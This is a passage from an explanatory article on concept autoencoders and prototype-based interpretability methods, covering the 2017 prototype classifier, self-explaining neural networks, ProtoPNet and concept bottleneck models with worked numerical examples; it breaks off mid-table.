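# Concept autoencoders and prototype-based explanation

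## Concepts, autoencoders and prototypes

A concept autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list. Each number serves as a "concept", a unit for explaining what the network does. Because the network learns these concepts from inputs without concept labels, they have no names, and developers usually convey what each one means by showing a few typical inputs, often called prototypes. The approach belongs to interpretability research, the part of machine learning concerned with making model outputs understandable to people. It developed through two designs, a 2017 classifier that compares inputs with learned prototypes and the 2018 self-explaining neural network, which computes its output from concepts and a weight for each. The approach's central difficulty is whether people can tell from the examples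 what the network computes.

### Why pixels explain so little

The simplest explanation of a prediction lists the input features and their weights. This works well for a linear model over a few meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) accept this in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, but describe several problems with images. Pixel-level explanations tend to be noisy and sensitive to imperceptible artefacts, and even a harmless change, such as adding the same constant to every pixel, can alter them. People also recognise a digit by its strokes rather than its pixels, and a doctor looking for a cancerous tumour considers the ruggedness, irregularity or elongation of the tissue.

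Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, make a related criticism of saliency maps, which shade each pixel by how strongly the output responds to it. Suppose the ears are brighter in one cat picture's map than in another's. Neither map has an entry for "ears", so a viewer who wants to know how much ears matter to the class "cat" has to inspect the pictures one at a time and guess. They also cite work in which networks with random weights produced saliency maps similar to those of the trained network, which casts doubt on whether the maps show what the network learned in training.

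Concept-based explanations use concepts instead of pixels as their units. A concept encoder h maps an input x to a small number k of values, h_1(x) to h_k(x), where h_i(x) is the activation of concept i on x. An explanation of a 28-by-28-pixel digit then has a handful of entries instead of the 784 in a pixel map, and each entry means the same thing in every picture. Unlike pixels, concepts need grounding, that is, a link to something a person can recognise. An expert who writes the encoder by hand supplies that link, but an encoder that learns from data comes without one.

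### What an autoencoder learns, and what it need not learn

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the code. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. The code normally contains fewer numbers than the input, so it cannot simply copy the input and instead comes to hold the information most useful for reconstructing the data. For example, the prototype classifier of Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, compresses the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into 40 numbers. The space of all possible codes is called the latent space.

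For example, suppose a four-pixel image has brightness values of 0.8 and 0.6 in its top row and 0.1 and 0.3 in its bottom row, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the encoder averages each row, the code is z = (0.7, 0.2). If the decoder then fills each row with its average, the reconstruction is 0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2. Every pixel is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04.

Anyone can name these two concepts: the brightness of the top row and the brightness of the bottom row. Now build a second autoencoder whose code mixes the first one's:

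u₁ = 0.6 z₁ + 0.8 z₂ and u₂ = 0.8 z₁ − 0.6 z₂

On the same image its code is (0.58, 0.44). Its decoder undoes the mixing (z₁ = 0.6 u₁ + 0.8 u₂ and z₂ = 0.8 u₁ − 0.6 u₂), recovers 0.7 and 0.2, and produces the same picture with the same error of 0.04. The two autoencoders' reconstructions match for every image, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them, even though 0.58 is not the brightness of anything in particular. Infinitely many other mixtures would allow equally good reconstruction, and a deep encoder can also mix the values nonlinearly, in ways that no two-line formula can describe.

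A low reconstruction error is evidence that the information survived compression, but not that any single number in the code corresponds to something a person could name, because the error doesn't measure that. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore set three requirements for learned concepts: fidelity (preserving relevant information), diversity (a few non-overlapping concepts should suffice for each input) and grounding.

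### Explaining by cases

Even if a number has no name, we can show people inputs that go with it. Explanation by example has a long history in artificial intelligence, much of it in case-based reasoning. *An introduction to case-based reasoning* (Kolodner, 1992) defines this as using old experiences to understand and solve new problems. For example, a doctor who sees an unusual combination of symptoms may remember an earlier patient and start from that diagnosis, though he still has to check it. Prototype explanations inherit what Kolodner calls the interpretive style, which uses old cases to justify a conclusion, as a lawyer does when arguing from precedent. They also inherit the problem of measuring similarity, because a reasoner has to retrieve an old case that is similar in the right respects.

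Case-based reasoning largely assumes that the store of cases is given. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) asked which few cases would help a person make sense of a large labelled data set. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate example and choose prototypes to minimise the number of examples not covered by a ball of their own class, plus the number of times a ball covers an example of another class, plus a small penalty for each prototype. Finding an exact solution is impractical for large data sets, so they add prototypes greedily, each time choosing the one that reduces the total most.

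On 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes, the version with the lowest test error kept 493 of the 1,194 zeros as prototypes but only 7 of the 1,005 ones, because people write zeros in more varied ways. The selected images were also sharper and more varied than the averages from a standard clustering method. However, the version that classified best is too long to read as a summary. It contains 3,372 prototypes, and all but the first 458 cover only one example, in effect themselves.

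*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) removed the need for class labels. Its statistical model sorts the data into clusters and, in the same process, picks one real observation to represent each cluster, together with the few features that matter in it. In a collection of recipes, it found a chili cluster, represented by an actual chili recipe, with beer, chili powder and tomato as the important features. In a test of whether people understood such clusters, 24 participants assigned recipes to them. They got 85.9% right when each cluster was shown as the ingredient list of its prototype, and 71.3% when it was shown as an equally long list of top ingredients from a standard topic model. Participants expressed no preference for either format, so they apparently did not notice that they did better with one. This is good evidence for whole examples over lists of features, but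 ingredients are words everyone already understands, so participants did not have to work out the meaning of a latent dimension.

### Three things called a prototype

In both of these earlier methods, a prototype is a real data point that represents its neighbours. Neural network researchers use the word more loosely. Li and colleagues note that it is overloaded, and in the literature on concepts it refers to at least three things that are easy to confuse.

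A *top example* is a real input on which a concept's activation is among the highest in the data set. To find top examples, a developer runs the trained encoder over the data and keeps the few inputs with the highest h_i(x). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ground their concepts this way.

A *learned prototype* is a point in latent space, a list of numbers as long as the code, that is learned along with the rest of the network. The network compares each new input's code with it. Because a list of 40 numbers is hard for people to interpret, Li and colleagues decode each prototype into an image. They also add training terms that pull each prototype close to the code of some training image, since otherwise it may not decode to anything recognizable. In few-shot learning, where a classifier has only a handful of examples per class, "prototype" often means the average of several codes.

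A *generated prototype* is an artificial input, made by a decoder or by optimisation, that is meant to show what a concept encodes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested searching for the input x that maximises concept i's activation, h_i(x), minus the sum of the other concepts' activations, but left the idea for future work.

The four-pixel autoencoder shows how much the choice matters. Its first concept is the brightness of the top row. In a varied data set, the top examples have white top rows and many different bottom rows, so someone who compares several of them can work out that the bottom row is irrelevant. The generated prototype maximises z₁ − z₂, so its top row is white and its bottom row is black. The bottom row is black only because z₂ is subtracted, since the concept ignores that row. Li and colleagues object more generally that an optimised image mixes what the network computes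 with the effects of any extra terms its makers added to get a presentable picture.

Top examples can also mislead. The strongest possible input for the mixed concept u₁ is an all-white image, from which a viewer would conclude that the concept is "brightness". That is roughly right, but it misses that the bottom row counts for a third more than the top. Top examples are also extremes, so they may not resemble the inputs that activate the concept moderately, which may be far more common. By contrast, the prototypes that Bien and Tibshirani's greedy procedure picks first have many other examples of their class close by.

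### Concepts with labels and concepts without

A concept bottleneck model gets round the naming problem by training on inputs labelled with named concepts as well as the final answer. It then predicts the answer from the concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts from the input and f predicts the output from those predictions. The two parts can be trained separately, or jointly by minimising the output error plus λ times the concept error. In their main example, x is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the output is a grade of arthritis severity.

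Because the grade is predicted only from the concepts, a user can overwrite a wrong concept and see how the grade changes. On about 36,000 x-rays, the joint version had a slightly lower root mean square error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, on grades from 0 to 3), and replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error to about 0.3. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 attributes, the joint version had an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

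Concept labels are harder to obtain than labels for the task itself, according to *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Some later methods, which the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) reviews, therefore take a list of concept words from an outside resource and represent each word through CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Concept labels also do not determine which features of an image a predicted concept depends on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Koh and colleagues had warned that on skewed data a model can reach high concept accuracy through a spurious correlation.

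Concepts learned without labels need no annotators and may capture regularities that no expert thought to list, but they may not match an expert's vocabulary. Koh and colleagues ran one of the few direct checks of this. They trained a self-explaining neural network on the knee x-rays without concept labels, then fitted linear probes, simple models that predict the ten clinical signs from the network's internal values. The average error was 0.68, the same as for probes on an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for most of the bottleneck models. The constraints meant to make the network interpretable therefore did not bring its representation closer to the clinicians' terms. The check covers only one data set, because the network needed too much memory to train on the bird images. It is also a demanding test, since an unlabelled concept could track something real that radiologists do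 not record. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that a network will learn doctors' concepts without being given labels for them.

### Built-in and post hoc explanation

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-interpretable networks, which produce an explanation along with each prediction, from post hoc methods, which apply a separate explainer to a trained network. Self-interpretable networks are also called "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable-by-design". The survey groups them into five families, including concept-based and prototype-based networks.

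Post hoc methods can also use concepts. In the method of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, a user collects a few dozen pictures of striped things, for example, along with some random pictures, and records how one layer of a trained network responds to each. A linear classifier then separates the two sets of responses, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents "striped". The method reports the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". Even random pictures yield some direction, so they repeat the fit, typically 500 times, and reject concepts whose scores are not consistent. The user of this method defines a concept with examples and then looks for a matching quantity inside the network, whereas a concept autoencoder learns the quantity first and examples are then used to explain it.

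The practical argument for post hoc methods is that many people already have a network that works well and do not want to rebuild it. Li and colleagues object that a separate explainer can yield several convincing but conflicting accounts of one classification, none of them the real reason for it. A built-in explanation partly avoids this problem because the network computes its output from the concepts it reports. But this only guarantees that the explanation shows how the output was calculated. Concept 3 may truly have raised the score for "7", but the pictures used to show people what concept 3 is are found by searching the data after training and play no part in the prediction. A self-explaining network that relies on top examples therefore still contains a post hoc step. Learned prototypes are better in this respect because the network uses the comparison with them to make its prediction,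 though people still see them only through a decoder.

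## A classifier that compares inputs with learned prototypes (2017)

In 2017, Li and colleagues built a classifier that combines an autoencoder with a small set of learned prototypes. The encoder converts each input into a code, and the rest of the classifier receives only the distances from that code to the prototypes. They tested it mainly on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

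### From an image to a prediction

For a digit, the network calculates its answer in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the image into a code z of 40 numbers, each between 0 and 1.
2. The prototype layer stores m prototypes, p₁ to pₘ, each of them also a list of 40 numbers. (For MNIST, m was 15.) It computes the squared distance dⱼ = ‖z − pⱼ‖² from the code to each prototype: subtract one list from the other, square the differences and add them up.
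3. A weight matrix W turns the distances into one score per class. The score for class k is vₖ = Wₖ₁d₁ + … + Wₖₘdₘ.
4. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It divides exp(vₖ) by the sum of the exponentials for all the classes.

The model uses the decoder only for training and for drawing the prototypes. The explanation of a prediction consists of the decoded prototypes, the input's distance to each, and the weights.

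Here is a prediction with invented numbers. Suppose that codes have only two entries and the network only has to tell 6s from 0s. Prototype A, at (0.6, 0.2), decodes to a 6, and prototype B, at (0.1, 0.7), decodes to a 0. A new image has the code (0.5, 0.4), so its squared distance is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 to A and 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 to B. Let each class have a weight of −10 for the prototype that looks like it and 2 for the other one:

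score for 6 = (−10 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.25) = 0

score for 0 = (2 × 0.05) + (−10 × 0.25) = −2.4

The softmax gives 6 a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2.4), or about 92%.

The classifier works largely by elimination. The image's small distance from A lowers the score for 6 only slightly, while its large distance from B lowers the score for 0 a lot. If a prototype has a strongly negative weight for a class, an image far from that prototype is therefore very unlikely to be assigned to that class. In the simplest version, each class has one prototype with a weight of −1 and all other weights are zero, so an image is assigned to the class of its nearest prototype. Li and colleagues usually let the network learn W instead, since nobody knows in advance how many prototypes each class needs.

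### What the training rewards

Training minimises a loss with four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, and R is the average squared reconstruction error. The other two terms are there for the sake of interpretability. With f(xᵢ) for the code of training image i, and n training images, they are:

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

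R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image. It is small when every prototype is near some training example, which helps keep the decoded prototypes recognisable. R₂ is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype, so it is small when every training example has a prototype nearby.

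A small example shows why the network needs both R₁ and R₂. Suppose four training images have single-number codes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Prototypes at 0.1 and 0.2 give a perfect R₁ of 0, but R₂ is about 0.21 because no prototype is close to the images at 0.8 and 0.9. Prototypes at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 reduce R₂ to 0.005, but R₁ rises to 0.03 because the prototype at 0.5 isn't close to any training image.

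Li and colleagues tested the two terms on computer-generated pictures of cars, classified by viewing angle. With both terms, the eleven decoded prototypes looked like cars. Removing R₁, or both terms, produced prototypes that did not look like real images. Removing only R₂ made some prototypes resemble each other, and the set did not cover the range of inputs. These results match the purpose of each term, although Li and colleagues judged them by eye.

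R₁ only pulls prototypes towards the training data. To save computation, training uses the nearest image in each random batch (250 images for MNIST) instead of searching the whole training set. A finished prototype is therefore close to real examples but need not match any of them exactly.

### Accuracy

The network classified 99.22% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly. Li and colleagues trained two similar networks for comparison. One had an ordinary layer in place of the prototype layer and scored 99.24%. The other also lacked the decoder, which made it a standard image classifier, and scored 99.23%. On the cars, the prototype network scored 93.5% and its ordinary counterpart 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, the prototype network scored 89.95%, within the range of 87.6% to 92.5% that the dataset's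 website listed for ordinary networks of similar complexity.

So the prototypes barely reduce accuracy on these tasks, but the tasks are easy ones with small, centred images. Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, later reran the network five times per setting. They got 99.0% on MNIST and about 90% on Fashion-MNIST, whether they used 10 prototypes or 50. Accuracy therefore gives little guidance on how many prototypes to use, or on whether the learned ones are good explanations.

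All the car prototypes decoded to the same "average" colour, and the clothing prototypes lacked stripes and other fine detail. Li and colleagues infer that the network does not use colour to classify a car's angle and relies more on outline than on detail to classify clothing. That may be right, but R₂ could also explain the average colour. It pulls a prototype towards the middle of the examples around it, and the middle of many differently coloured cars could decode to an average colour even if the distances to the prototypes still depended on colour. Recolouring a car and measuring its distances again would help to settle the question.

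### The 2 that counts against 7 and 8

The 15 decoded digits were sharp and mostly looked like real handwriting. There were three 6s, three 2s, two 3s and one of every other digit. The 6s differed in their angle and in where the loop closed. One test image of a 6 was closer to the three 6 prototypes than to any others, and clearly closest to one of them. The network gave "6" a probability of 99.99% for this image.

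For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight belongs to the digit that the picture resembles. The prototype that looks like a 0, for example, has a weight of −25.66 for class 0 and no other weight below −1.77. The exception is one of the 2s. Here are some of the weights for the three prototypes that look like a 2:

| Prototype | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 7 | Class 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
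| First 2 | −5.63 | −8.78 | −0.36 | 1.69 |
| Second 2 | 1.49 | −13.31 | 1.59 | 3.18 |
| Third 2 | −0.62 | −2.69 | −4.82 | −4.14 |

The third 2 has more negative weights for 7 and 8 than for 2. Li and colleagues suggest that the three classes share this prototype. It looks like a 7 if you cover its tail, and like an 8 if you join its upper-left end to its lower-right end. This explanation is plausible, but it occurs to a viewer who has already seen the weights. Few people would guess from the picture alone that the main use of this 2 is to rule out 7s and 8s.

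The mismatch can reverse the meaning of the explanation. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Each unit of squared distance from the third 2 lowers the score for 7 by 4.82 but the score for 2 by only 2.69. If the other distances stay the same, moving an image away from this picture of a 2 makes "2" more likely relative to "7", by a factor of e^2.13, or more than eight, per unit. Someone who saw only the picture and a small distance would conclude that the resemblance had counted in favour of 2, when it had in fact favoured 7 over 2.

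Even in a network that computes its output from prototypes, a reader may need to look at the weights to tell what role a prototype plays, because its appearance may not show this. With 15 prototypes and ten classes there are 150 weights, which a patient reader can check, but the number grows quickly as classes and prototypes are added. Li and colleagues claim only that users can partially trace how the network classified an input.

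### Comparing parts instead of whole images

Whole-image prototypes suit centred digits better than photographs of birds, which vary in pose and background. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder also fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images. Their network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder and compares parts of images with learned prototypes.

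An ordinary image network first turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of codes, each describing one region. A prototype is a single code of the same length. ProtoPNet measures the squared distance d² from the prototype to each of the 49 codes and converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. It then keeps the highest score. A high score means some region of the photograph is close to the prototype in latent space. For example, a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Ignoring ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

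Each class has ten prototypes of its own. Training proceeds in three stages:

1. The network learns its codes and prototypes together. A cluster cost, which resembles R₂, pulls at least one region of every training image towards a prototype of its own class. A new separation cost pushes all its regions away from the prototypes of other classes.
2. ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest code of a region in a training image of the same class. R₁ only encouraged prototypes to be near real examples, whereas after this step every prototype is one.
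3. The network adjusts the final weights, with a penalty that drives the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes towards zero.

The third stage removes most of the reasoning by elimination that the 2017 classifier relied on. A bird scores highly as a red-bellied woodpecker because its head and wing match that species' prototypes (with scores of 6.499 and 4.392 in one example), and hardly at all because it fails to match other species. Since each prototype belongs to one class from the start, a case like the third 2 is much less likely. Replacing the prototypes in the second stage could change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little, the top two classes' scores are far enough apart, and certain other conditions hold.

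Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the original on photographs of 200 bird species, cropped to the bird. Accuracy rose by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points in two cases and fell by 0.3 to 3.5 points in the other four. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, close to the best networks of the time, but gave readers about 30 prototypes per species to examine instead of ten. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) acknowledges that ProtoPNet is also harder to train than an ordinary network.

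ProtoPNet uses parts of real images as prototypes and works on realistic photographs, but it can no longer draw a prototype. To illustrate one, it enlarges the coarse 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the training image and puts a box around the most active area. The box shows roughly where the match is, but not whether the network is responding to colour, shape or texture there. A code in a deep network can also depend on pixels outside its own grid square. Parts that are close in latent space may not look alike to people, and later researchers exploited this gap with small changes to the input. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that ProtoPNet's developers had measured its accuracy but not its interpretability.

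*P2ExNet* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2020) combines prototypes of parts with a decoder for time series, such as the pen movements that form a character. The network was more accurate than an ordinary counterpart on four of eight datasets and less accurate on the other four. The decoder can generate a prototype in the form of an input, so the researchers could paste one into a series and classify the result. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the network's accuracy was 93.95% on the original series, 93.54% with the best-matching prototype pasted in, and 11% with the worst-matching one. This test is better evidence of a prototype's role than its appearance, because it measures the prototype's effect on the prediction. However, the pasted segments covered more than two thirds of the series on that dataset, so the test provides little evidence about fine details.

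### A distribution in place of a point

People write a 4 in many ways, and any fixed number of prototypes will represent some of them poorly. Vadillo and colleagues therefore replaced the 2017 network's point prototypes with probability distributions. Each class has one Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in latent space with a learned centre and spread. To classify an image, the network draws one prototype from each Gaussian, computes the distances and class probabilities, repeats this with new draws, and averages the results. As in the simplest version of the 2017 classifier, the weights are fixed at −1 for each class's own prototype and 0 elsewhere, which prevents the mismatch between a prototype's class and its weights.

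The repeated draws also show how much to trust an explanation. If an image is about as close to the 4s as to the 9s, the two sets of distances overlap, and the user can look at samples of both digits to see why the case is ambiguous. If the image is far from every digit's prototypes, none of them explains it well. Vadillo and colleagues tested a network trained on digits with pictures of clothing, and it flagged almost all of them as far from its prototypes.

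They then had the network reject the inputs furthest from the prototypes by this measure. At one threshold, rejecting 3.0% of the MNIST digits raised its accuracy on the rest from 99.4% to 99.9%, and rejecting 9.2% of the Fashion-MNIST pictures raised it from 92.0% to 95.6%. The rejected inputs were hard to classify; the 2017 network misclassified about 24% of those digits and 40% of those pictures.

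The new network was more accurate than the rerun of the 2017 design, but not because of the distributions. When Vadillo and colleagues gave point prototypes the same improved autoencoder and training, the average difference in accuracy was below 0.2 percentage points. The distributions add variety and a measure of uncertainty, but people see a selection of samples instead of a short fixed list of prototypes that they could study once and remember. The method also needs a fairly small latent space, because Vadillo and colleagues found it difficult to fit the distributions in very high dimensions.

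### The line in 2025 and 2026

Most later work follows ProtoPNet rather than the autoencoder. A table of 14 models in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024) lists only the 2017 network as having whole-image prototypes. The 2025 survey by Ji and colleagues describes the usual method as learning prototypes, moving them onto real examples, and then refitting the final weights. It also describes variations, such as prototypes arranged in a decision tree, a pool of prototypes shared by all classes, and human feedback to correct bad prototypes. Other researchers tie prototypes to labelled concepts.

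Redundancy, which R₂ was meant to prevent, is still a problem. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), unconstrained prototypes drift towards the single most telling region of the image, so several of them may show the same part of a bird. *Diverse by Design* (2026) addresses this with an architecture that assigns prototypes one to one, and reports 81.69% accuracy on the bird photographs, with scores of 0.596 for coverage and 0.427 for diversity. Such scores allow networks to be compared on more than accuracy, though a varied set of prototypes is not necessarily one that people understand. *OPAL* (2026) criticises ProtoPNet's several training stages and extra loss terms, and aims for a prototype network that is as simple to train as an ordinary one.

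A list of prototypes and similarity scores does not show how many of them were enough to determine the prediction. Abductive explanations address this by giving a set of facts that guarantees the output, whatever the values of everything left out. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends these explanations to prototype networks that measure similarity in different ways.

Some researchers now leave the trained network unchanged and look for prototypes in the features it already has. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) does this with a large network for images of the digestive tract and turns the results into if–then rules. This avoids retraining, which is attractive when the network is large and already works well. But unlike in the 2017 design, the features can't adapt to make the prototypes clearer. It is hard to tell from accuracy figures how much this matters. The paper makes no numerical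 comparison with networks trained together with their prototypes, on the ground that such a comparison would mix up the quality of the features with the effect of retraining them.

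## Concepts from experts or an autoencoder, explained by their strongest examples (2018)

The 2017 classifier always explains a prediction by distances to prototypes. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the self-explaining neural network (SENN), a more general design that works with any small set of concepts. A concept encoder h turns the input x into concept activations, and a second network gives each concept a relevance score. The output is normally the sum of the activations multiplied by their scores. The choice of h strongly affects how readable the explanation is.

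### Five kinds of concept encoder

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola name several options for h. The table shows an example of each, applied to the four-pixel image from earlier, which has brightness values of 0.8 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.3 in the bottom row.

| Concept encoder | Calculation in this example | h(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Leave x as it is | (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |
| Sums over parts of the input | Add up each row | (1.4, 0.4) |
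| Expert-designed extractor | Top row minus bottom row | 1.0 |
| Distance to a prototype | Distance from x to the image (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.55 |
| Learned code | The mixed code of the second autoencoder | (0.58, 0.44) |

Raw inputs work well as concepts when every number in the data already has a meaning. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used them for COMPAS, a data set that pairs facts about criminal defendants, such as the number of prior offences, with a company's scores for their risk of reoffending. For images, explanations based on raw inputs are the same pixel maps that concepts were supposed to replace.

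Sums over parts have the form h(x) = Ax, where A is a Boolean mask, a matrix of ones and zeros that selects the inputs to add. In the table, the rows of A are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Such a concept is easy to explain by pointing at the region it covers. But somebody has to choose the regions, and the sum loses the arrangement of values inside them. For example, a top row of 0.6 and 0.8 would also give 1.4. A fixed region also covers a different part of a digit when the digit moves.

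An expert-designed extractor measures a property that someone picked in advance. The one in the table is a simple image filter that responds to a horizontal edge between a bright area and a dark one. For a tumour, the extractors could measure how rugged or elongated the tissue is. For text, *SelfExplain* (2021) uses phrases as concepts. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, splits each sentence into nested phrases, and the classifier scores each phrase for relevance. In "the plot drags badly", the phrases would include "the plot" and "drags badly". These concepts are already in words, so readers don't need examples to understand them.

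The 2017 classifier is a special case of the new design in which the concepts are distances to prototypes. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) treats these distances as h(x) and the classifier's fixed weights as relevance scores that are the same for every input. In the paper's copy of the network, one handwritten 2 was at distances of 0.23 and 0.34 from the two prototypes of a 2, and between 1.1 and 2.34 from the other thirteen. A small distance means that the prototype resembles the input, whereas people usually read a high activation as a strong match. Illustrating such a concept with the images that have the highest values would therefore show the ones least like the prototype.

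A learned code comes from an encoder trained on the data. For MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a layer with one output per concept. They deliberately kept this encoder simpler than the network that computes the relevance scores. The architecture does not tie any output to a particular property of a digit.

Researchers still divide interpretable networks in much the same way. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes a backbone that turns the input into a hidden representation, a map from that representation to concepts, and a map from the concepts to the prediction. Its list of common concept maps includes concept bottlenecks, prototypes, probes and sparse autoencoders, which are autoencoders trained so that only a few of their units are active on each input. The backbone has changed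 most since 2018, because many concept encoders now start from the features of a large trained network instead of pixels.

### Expert knowledge or learned concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer concepts from experts and suggest learning them only when expert knowledge is unavailable. But in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, four graduate students who rebuilt SENN from scratch write that having experts create the concepts is expensive and in many cases infeasible. The amount of work depends on the concept. A formula for elongation has to be written only once, and applying it to a million images takes almost no extra work. If only radiologists can judge a concept, they have to label thousands of images before a network can learn to predict it.

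A cheaper substitute is to ask a large language model for a list of relevant concepts. But *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* argues that this assumes we already know which concepts the trained network has learned. The list may include concepts the network doesn't use and omit ones it does.

Coverage is a problem for human lists too. According to *Concepts from Representations* (2026), people and language models usually write these lists without looking at the training data or the image encoder. Their concepts may miss how the images in a particular data set vary, or describe differences that the encoder can hardly detect. *FACE* (2025) adds that hand-picked concepts limit how far a method can scale and introduce human bias. Learned concepts have better coverage because they come from the data. However, a small code still has to leave something out, and minimizing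 reconstruction error will not necessarily preserve what an expert would have kept.

Handcrafted concepts have the great advantage of a known meaning. If an extractor computes the ratio of a tissue region's length to its width, a doctor can check the formula and know what a value of 3 means. This works only if the formula is easy to understand. The students quote machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton's warning that linear models often need heavily hand-engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, and that such features may not be very interpretable. An expert may therefore have to choose between a few familiar measurements and a set that makes the model more accurate but is hard to interpret.

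On balance, using expert concepts makes sense where good ones exist, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recommend. SENN can also combine expert concepts, such as a few clinical measurements, with learned ones, since it only requires each concept to be a number. The learned concepts would still need an explanation.

### Fidelity through reconstruction

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola pair each of their three requirements for learned concepts with a technique. They use an autoencoder for fidelity, sparsity for diversity, and top examples for grounding. The autoencoder learns together with the rest of the network, which minimises

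L = L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂)

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second keeps the relevance scores stable. The third term is the concept loss L_h, weighted by ξ. A decoder h_dec rebuilds the input from the concepts, x̂ = h_dec(h(x)), and L_h penalises the difference between x and x̂.

The formula has no separate term for sparsity, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely on sparsity for diversity. In their appendix, they set ξ to 0.00002 and call it the sparsity strength, but in the formula ξ multiplies the reconstruction penalty. The students' version has separate penalties for reconstruction and sparsity, and the sample settings published with *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* give the concept loss a weight of 1 and sparsity a weight of 0.00002. So the original number was probably the weight of a sparsity penalty missing from the printed formula. If 0.00002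 multiplied the reconstruction error, a digit with a squared error of 50 would add only 0.001 to the loss, and training would do little to make the network preserve the image.

*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), which applies a sparse autoencoder to pathology slides, gives the usual form of such a loss:

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ₁‖h‖₁

Here ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations, so the penalty is smallest when most of them are zero. That autoencoder has more concepts than inputs, so it could copy its input without the sparsity penalty. SENN's code is too short to copy the input.

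Fidelity means preserving *relevant* information, but squared error weights every pixel equally. A thick stroke covers many pixels, so the code has to record thickness even if it doesn't affect which digit the image shows. The small gap at the top that distinguishes some 4s from 9s covers few pixels, so losing it adds little to the error. The prediction term helps with the 4s and 9s because it also trains the encoder and penalises confusing the two, but it does not remove thickness from the code. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* makes this criticism and argues that a user should not have to work out which concepts are irrelevant to the prediction.

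In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer recommended rejection and raised a deeper problem. The reviewer argued that a suitable reconstruction error would have to ignore noise and measure only whether the interpretable features survive, but that designing one would require detailed knowledge of those features across the whole data set. Without such an error, the reviewer argued, nothing guarantees that the learned features are any more interpretable than the input. This objection is correct about guarantees, and the mixed four-pixel code is an example of it. Still, a learned concept might turn out to be readable without a guarantee, and people can check this afterwards.

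### Few active concepts can still overlap

Diversity requires few concepts per input and no overlap between them, but sparsity addresses only their number. The students give the example of a concept that represents both the thickness and the roundness of a digit.

Suppose that a data set contains thick and thin 0s and thick and thin 1s. One encoder has four concepts, for thick, thin, round and straight. A second encoder also has four, but each stands for a combination:

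| Image | Thick, thin, round, straight | Thick and round, thin and round, thick and straight, thin and straight |
|---|---|---|
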